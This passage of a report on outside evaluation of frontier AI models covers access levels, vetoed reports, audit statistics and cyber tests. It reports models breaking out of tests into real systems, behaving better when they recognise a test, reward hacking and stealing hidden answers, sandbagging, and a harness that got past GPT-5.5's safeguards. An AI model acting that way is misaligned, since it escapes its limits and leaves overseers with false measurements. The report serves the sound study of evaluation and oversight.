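Suppose that evaluators complete 100 assessments, of which 30 are unfavourable, and that developers veto publication of half the unfavourable ones and none of the others. The public then sees 85 reports, of which 15 are unfavourable. Anyone who judged the industry by the published reports would think that about 18% of assessments were unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%, even though every report was accurate.

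Evaluators also leave favourable assessments unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff time or a test that nobody thinks worth writing up. If that happens to 20% of the 70 favourable assessments, the figures become:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Published | 56 | 15 | 21% |
| Unpublished | 14 | 15 | 52% |

Someone who knows only that an assessment took place and that no report has appeared should now raise their estimate of an unfavourable result from 30% to 52%.

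The inference from a missing report depends on how often favourable assessments also go unpublished. If evaluators published every favourable assessment, each missing report would mean a veto, and a developer could hardly use one without revealing it. If half of the favourable assessments went unpublished, the missing reports would include 35 favourable assessments and the 15 vetoed ones. Unfavourable assessments would then make up 30% of the missing reports, the same share as among all assessments, so readers could infer nothing about a result from its absence.

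Evaluators could therefore weaken a developer's veto by announcing each assessment when it begins and later listing it as published, delayed or blocked, with a reason. SecureBio already promises either a report or a shorter statement for results it considers suitable for disclosure. Announcing assessments would not be possible under an agreement that keeps their existence secret, and readers would then not know that a report was missing.

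The calculation also assumes that evaluators write the same report whether or not a developer can block it. If some evaluators soften their findings to avoid a veto, their individual reports will be misleading, as well as the published reports as a whole.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators publish

Advance notice is valuable largely because it gives developers time to repair faults. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that developers make such repairs. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the study classed 211 of them as adverse test results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers'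 own safety frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

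The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. If Plumb warns Corvid about a fault and Corvid repairs it before launch without mentioning Plumb, the study would count that as no response. Companies may have good reason to keep some repairs quiet, since a detailed account of a new filter could help people get round it. Still, outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from neglect, so they have no basis for scoring a company's silence as either.

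The study could also count only published findings. Any that a developer vetoed are missing from the 211, and the published reports don't show whether the developer fixed the fault before blocking publication.

The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, transport and finance. The reply that US auditing standards require would be a modest start. If each assessment included the developer's statement of what it planned to change and by when, the next evaluator could check whether it had done so.

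## How much of the system outside evaluators may see

A developer that cannot edit a report can still limit its contents by restricting what the evaluator sees. Plumb had black-box access to Heron, so it could count refusals but could not look inside the model for their causes. How much more access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make.

### Four kinds of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access to a model. Their version of black-box access can include more than a customer gets, such as early checkpoints, a helpful-only model, a switch for the safety filters, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, including the probability it gives to each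 possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

"Outside-the-box" access covers the company and its records. It includes internal test results, descriptions of the training data, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

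| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "Heron can write a working attack" | "Heron has no hidden trigger that makes it help attackers" |
| Grey-box | "Heron failed our attack tasks even after we fine-tuned it to attempt them" | "Heron's good behaviour does not depend on recognising a test" |
| White-box | "Suppressing Heron's internal signs of recognising a test did not make it behave worse on our tasks" | "Corvid is not using a more dangerous model internally" |
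| Outside-the-box | "Corvid ran the tests that its own safety policy requires" | "Heron behaves as Corvid's documents describe" |

Black-box tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. One transcript of a working attack proves that the attack is possible, but if Heron refused 300 requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit applies only to requests like the ones Plumb sent.

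Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". Plumb would need to send the request about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If Corvid revealed the word probabilities, Plumb could read the figure after a single request. Fine-tuning helps evaluators tell whether a model is unable to do a task or just unwilling, since a model that still fails after being trained on the task probably lacks the skill.

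White-box methods have found harmful behaviour in open models that ordinary prompts missed. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried these methods on a closed model, so the evidence for the methods' value came from models that anyone could download.

Reviewing a company's records can also save an evaluator from repeating expensive work. Before releasing its gpt-oss models with open weights, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than run similar experiments themselves. Such reviewers can find a badly designed experiment, but they have to trust that the company's results are genuine and complete.

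### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and a filter switch | Topics in the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
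| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

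They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. The three parts of a level also affect one another. An evaluator with only five days can make little use of a thick file of internal reports. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because it lets evaluators make precise estimates from fewer requests.

In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify.

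| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor could catch | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work and selective reporting of results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
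| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The names AL3 and AAL-3 are easy to confuse. With AL3 access to Heron, Plumb could inspect every activation but might still know nothing about a second model that Corvid uses only in-house. An AAL-3 audit would cover both models, because the auditor could examine any system or decision in the company. The assurance levels also set conditions for auditors. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must pay them.

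Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time; they intended it for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The basic terms are not standard. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores that a model converts into word probabilities, in their lowest level, but Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A scorecard that reports "black-box access" should therefore list what the evaluator received.

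### What developers have provided

The most detailed comparison of technical access comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator sheet, which relies largely on companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access listed | Longest continuous access | Limits on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only model, filters off | Two to three weeks | Not listed |
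| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model, filters off | Three to five weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only model, filters off | More than five weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only model, filters off | Not listed | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release versions | Not listed | Not listed |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week.

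None of these entries mentions grey-box or white-box access, and most do not even reach AL1. OpenAI supplied the right versions of GPT-5 but not the full 20 business days, and Google DeepMind's deepest access did not include a helpful-only model. xAI's answer comes closest to AL1 on versions and time, but it conflicts with the finding by Charnock and colleagues that no leading developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them which account is right.

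Government institutes have sometimes seen more of the system. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes details of how their safety filters work, including known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. Companies have generally been less willing to share documents. For METR's test of GPT-5, OpenAI stated that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful but much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

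Access to internal models and their chains of thought improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

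Access after an accident can be much narrower. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the investigators had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved.

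Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used this incident to argue that the timing of access matters as much as its depth. It happened well before the model was finished, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle watch a model throughout its development, and METR now has employee-like access at Anthropic.

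Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to settle the extent of such access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

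The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected that the pilots fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Still, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners. OpenAI had also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Otherwise, readers of Apollo's eventual report might not know how little of the company it covered.

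### When deeper access improves an audit

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from more access, more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap between the groups runs from 0 to 1. Larger auditors reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. It makes sense that deeper access helped little, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

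In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on detecting these substitutions by how often they would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Seeing the model's raw score as well raised their result by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11, to about 0.69. On average, then, even auditors with full access missed many substitutions.

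The third task is closest to a test of an AI company's product. Auditors had to distinguish four open language models' lies from their honest replies. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer of activations nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the score reached 0.98.

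Sharing one layer and keeping the rest private may not let auditors detect lies unlike those they trained on. The auditors had trained on labelled lies from models that had been told to lie. When they faced other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knew a dangerous fact, the average score of the best-equipped auditors fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the auditors of two of the models did no better than guessing, and access to activations made detection slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditors had learned features specific to the lies in their training examples.

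These results don't support a single access requirement for every audit. A regulator checking for discrimination might do better to ask for more queries, whereas one looking for substituted answers needs to see inside the model. But the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can make a black-box result misleading even if the evaluator does everything else well. Suppose Heron recognises 80% of Plumb's tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Plumb would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. Real users would encounter a rate of 10% if their requests never looked like tests.

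Evaluators can detect some of a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among several recent models that speculated in writing about being in a test. To find out whether such thoughts affect behaviour, evaluators have to edit them, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of a version of the o3 model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

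Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 0.8%. An outside evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

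Apollo argues that outsiders should get tools equivalent to those a company's own testers use, including a version of the model with these signals suppressed. Apollo's business is testing for deception, so it would benefit from such access, but the o3 result strongly supports its argument, because a black-box test of that model would have underestimated how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

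White-box tools have problems too. A detector of test awareness might fail in unfamiliar situations, as the lie detectors did. Suppressing an internal signal may also disturb other parts of the model, so the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. Evaluators can check for this by making random changes of the same size and comparing the results, but this check also requires white-box access.

### The security case against wider access

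Developers have good reasons to worry about what evaluators could leak. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a stolen copy of the weights would give a rival the whole model. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on these dangers in a project that Google supported. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identified seven risks:

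- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after a project ends

They then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Permission to read a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, while permission to change them rates high for tampering. Someone who can only send ordinary requests may still, with enough of them, find ways past the safeguards or train a copy of the model on its replies. The ratings are expert judgements about what could happen, and many of the examples do not involve evaluators.

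A model can leak when outsiders receive a complete copy. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work with activations through a controlled connection or on its premises. Secure hardware may eventually allow tests that expose neither the weights nor the evaluators' questions.

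Hurel and colleagues match each risk with precautions, such as login details that expire automatically, security checks on staff and environments from which nobody can export files. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms. These measures seem proportionate, but some could undermine a test. They also recommend that developers review the pattern of evaluators' queries to catch attempts at copying a model. If Corvid did this, it could also learn Plumb's held-out requests. As a compromise, Corvid could log who connected and how many requests they sent, and inspect the contents only with Plumb's agreement.

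Evaluations can also cause harm outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests run by outside partners, the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular. The models had reduced safeguards and could reach the internet. The institute had allowed this to make its test realistic, while Irregular had made a configuration error. In Irregular's test, a model got into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI promised to review how it approves higher-risk tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how partners isolate, monitor and stop these tests.

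These incidents justify stricter control of test environments, but they give little reason not to let evaluators see more of a model. Reading Heron's activations would not connect it to the internet. Developers have also had similar accidents in their own tests, so excluding outside evaluators would not remove the danger. OpenAI itself said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

### What the law requires

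The European Union has the most detailed rules on evaluators' access. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must use qualified independent evaluators unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. They also must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission, which would protect Plumb's held-out requests.

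The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also asks for "appropriate" access, but does not set a single list of what that must include in every case. Companies can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. In Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

Readers of the Code also disagree about who is entitled to white-box access. One of its appendices mentions activations and chains of thought as examples of adequate access. The Future of Life Institute applies this passage to outside evaluators, while Apollo describes it as a standard for in-house teams. Apollo wants governments to issue guidelines that define state-of-the-art access for outside evaluators.

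Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as supplying misleading information in response to a request. A private evaluator such as Plumb would benefit from these powers only if the Commission appointed it.

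California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. A developer could therefore be penalised for inventing a test result, but probably not for accurately reporting the result of a weak test.

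SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar publication duties and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

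Congress could replace parts of these state laws. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

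## Checking the safety numbers that developers publish

A law against false statements does little about a figure that is accurate but easily misread. Suppose Corvid reports in its system card that Heron gave harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 requests (1%) for help with making poisons. To check this figure, Plumb needs enough detail to rerun the test and a way to decide whether a different result means that something is wrong with Corvid's figure.

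Two documents describe what a report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives similar advice to outside evaluators, mainly for tests in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks.

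### Seven steps

The table combines the two sets of requirements and matches them to the steps of a check.

| Step | What the published report has to disclose |
|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | The threat that the test relates to, and the scores that would point to a dangerous ability or rule it out |
| 2. Identify the model version and settings | The exact version, whether it matches the released one, and the harness, tools and safeguards in use |
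| 3. Obtain the items and scoring rules | The number of items and how the tester chose them, an example, the source of the answer key, and how the graders worked |
| 4. Rerun the test | The prompting methods, the number of runs, and the limits on attempts, time and text |
| 5. Read a sample of transcripts | How the tester looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and faulty items, and how confirmed cases changed the score |
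| 6. Compare the results | Average or best scores, with a margin of error |
| 7. Explain any gap | Results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean |

The first thing to check is the claim, because it determines which test is appropriate. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do, claims about whether its safeguards withstand an attack, and comparisons between models. Corvid's 1% measures how Heron responds to plain requests. It doesn't show that Heron lacks dangerous knowledge, or that its filters would stop a determined attacker. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say whether they set their danger thresholds before running the test. Otherwise, a developer could see a score of 65% and then set the threshold at 70%.

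Settings can affect scores in ways an outsider would not guess. On two chemical and biological tests, the version of OpenAI's o1 model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Developers can also change the test items. For its o3 model, OpenAI made ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures, open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. An evaluator who reran the original could get a very different score even if neither side made a mistake. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

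Plumb should read transcripts before comparing totals, because some faults raise a score and others lower it. A model may score too high because it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat. It may score too low because some items are impossible, because it refuses to try, or because it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). On a test of dangerous skills, a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

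To explain a gap, Plumb should change one thing at a time. It could start by scoring Corvid's transcripts with its own grader. If that alone moves the rate from 1% to 3%, the two sides disagree about what counts as harmful, not about how Heron behaved. If the rate stays at 1%, Plumb could next run Corvid's requests through its own harness.

A report can meet all 28 STREAM criteria and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, but they warn that the total measures only the quality of the reporting and that nobody should use it to judge whether a model is safe. A scorecard that used these points would measure how openly developers report their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) instead proposes labelling individual scores without grading them. The labels show, among other things, whether anyone else could rerun the test,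 who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others. Labels like these would suit a scorecard that mixes developers' own figures with independent ones.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

Plumb sends Heron 400 requests of the same kind and gets 12 harmful answers, a rate of 3%. That is three times Corvid's figure, but both counts are small, so Plumb has to estimate how likely such a gap is to arise by chance.

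If the two tests share one true rate, the best estimate of it comes from pooling them: 22 harmful answers in 1,400, or 1.57%. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is then

√(0.0157 × 0.9843 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) = 0.0074, or 0.74 percentage points.

Dividing the observed gap of 2 points by its standard error gives a z of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 150 comparisons. This estimate is rough because there are so few harmful answers, and an exact calculation gives about once in 70. Either way, Plumb has good reason to look for a cause. The size of the gap is still uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points.

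A smaller rerun would have provided much weaker evidence. If Plumb had sent 100 requests and received 3 harmful answers, the rate would still have been 3%, but z would have been only about 1.8, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, Corvid and Plumb would each need to send about 2,300 requests.

These calculations assume that each request provides independent evidence. Suppose Plumb had written only 40 requests and sent each one ten times, and that all 12 harmful answers came from two of those requests. Its evidence would be closer to 2 failures in 40 than to 12 in 400. A report should therefore give the number of different requests as well as the total number sent. If Plumb reuses Corvid's requests, it should compare the results request by request, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

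Checking many figures also raises the risk of a false accusation. A system card may contain dozens of results, and an evaluator who rechecks 30 accurate ones at the usual 95% confidence level has a 79% chance of finding at least one apparent discrepancy. Plumb can avoid accusing a developer falsely by retesting any suspicious figure on new requests.

A model that fails none of its test trials may still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose Corvid also reports that Heron gave no harmful answers to 300 requests about explosives. Heron's true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of giving 300 safe answers in a row. When a test records no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

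A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers for every million such requests. Corvid would need about 30,000 requests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. If Plumb repeated the test and found two failures in 300, that would not contradict Corvid's zero, because if Heron had the same failure rate in both tests, two failures would both occur in Plumb's test about one time in four.

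### Honest testers with different numbers

Statistics can rule out chance, but large gaps between results often come from decisions about how to run or score a test. METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. OpenAI reports that the estimate for the same model and tasks fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded these successes. Anyone who had only the original pass marks would have had no reason to doubt the first figure.

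GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even more. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

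METR considered none of these a robust measurement, partly because it had too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were 16 hours or longer. METR's standard method seems right for assessing useful work, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the job. But the cheating itself is the more important result when judging whether the model is trustworthy.

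METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Evaluators can also make mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026 that had affected its measurements. The page also links to METR's raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can look for other errors. METR normally runs each task six times. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

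Testers also decide how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may read and write during a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI says that evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could report its result accurately and still make the model look less dangerous than it is.

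Readers also need to know how many runs each part of such a result is based on. In an AI Security Institute chart for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, the results for three of the models were averaged over 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. For those models, the results at the higher token counts were the least certain, though they were the closest to what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

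OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well. If an attack works only once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The results of safeguard tests also depend on how much effort the testers put in. The institute's experts found one way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the method throughout a conversation. A tester who only typed requests by hand might have reported much stronger safeguards.

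Sometimes two testers have used different models with the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier checkpoint. With so few attempts, two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. The model had probably improved, and a report that gave only its name would have hidden the change.

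### Rerunning a test or reviewing its method

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes for using outside assessors: to confirm the developer's own work, to test the same safety claim by a different method, or to supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. To confirm a result, assessors can rerun the test, review its method, or examine the whole argument from the evidence to the release decision.

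A rerun can expose a programming error, a scoring bias or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But it is expensive and requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. A rerun also repeats any fault in the test's design. If a cybersecurity exercise measures skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems, a perfect rerun will produce the same misleading score.

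Reviewing the method can reveal that kind of fault, but it can miss errors in how the developer ran the test. If a bug in Corvid's software recorded every blank reply as a refusal, Plumb might find it by rerunning the test, but a written description of the scoring rules would not reveal it.

The outside assessment of gpt-oss was a review of OpenAI's methods for testing whether fine-tuning could bring the models to the level of danger the company calls "High" in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the reviewers transcripts from its tests and details of the fine-tuning, and asked for recommendations. Some of these changed the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could judge both the advice and the company's response.

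OpenAI didn't ask outsiders to repeat the work because, it argued, few organisations apart from the large AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills. This is reasonable, because a weak attempt to make the models dangerous could have produced a falsely reassuring result. But the decision left the reviewers dependent on OpenAI's own runs. It might be better for reviewers to choose a few experiments after reading the methods, and then repeat those or watch the company do so. Because the gpt-oss weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can also try the fine-tuning independently.

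### An outside test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In December 2026, an outside test supported OpenAI's claim that its own models were dangerous. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when given only a general goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach this level. It later gave the rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

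The UK institute tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in.

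| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it had tested the same claim by a different method, so a bug in OpenAI's own tests could not have caused the agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also strengthens the evidence, because it shows that the network was not easy for every recent model.

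Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains several limits of the test for general readers. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The GPT-6.2 Astra results come from a pre-release version, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November.

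Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as for zero failures. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much better evidence of the model's reliability on Zero Energy than of its chances elsewhere. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, which matters if any of them stopped because the model was stuck.

Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second of OpenAI's conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to the first, because its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any "Elite" challenges. These results are consistent with the rating, since a model has to meet only one condition. OpenAI's decision looks sound, although repeating the Zero Energy test without the setup error would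 strengthen the case for it.

### When outside results disagree

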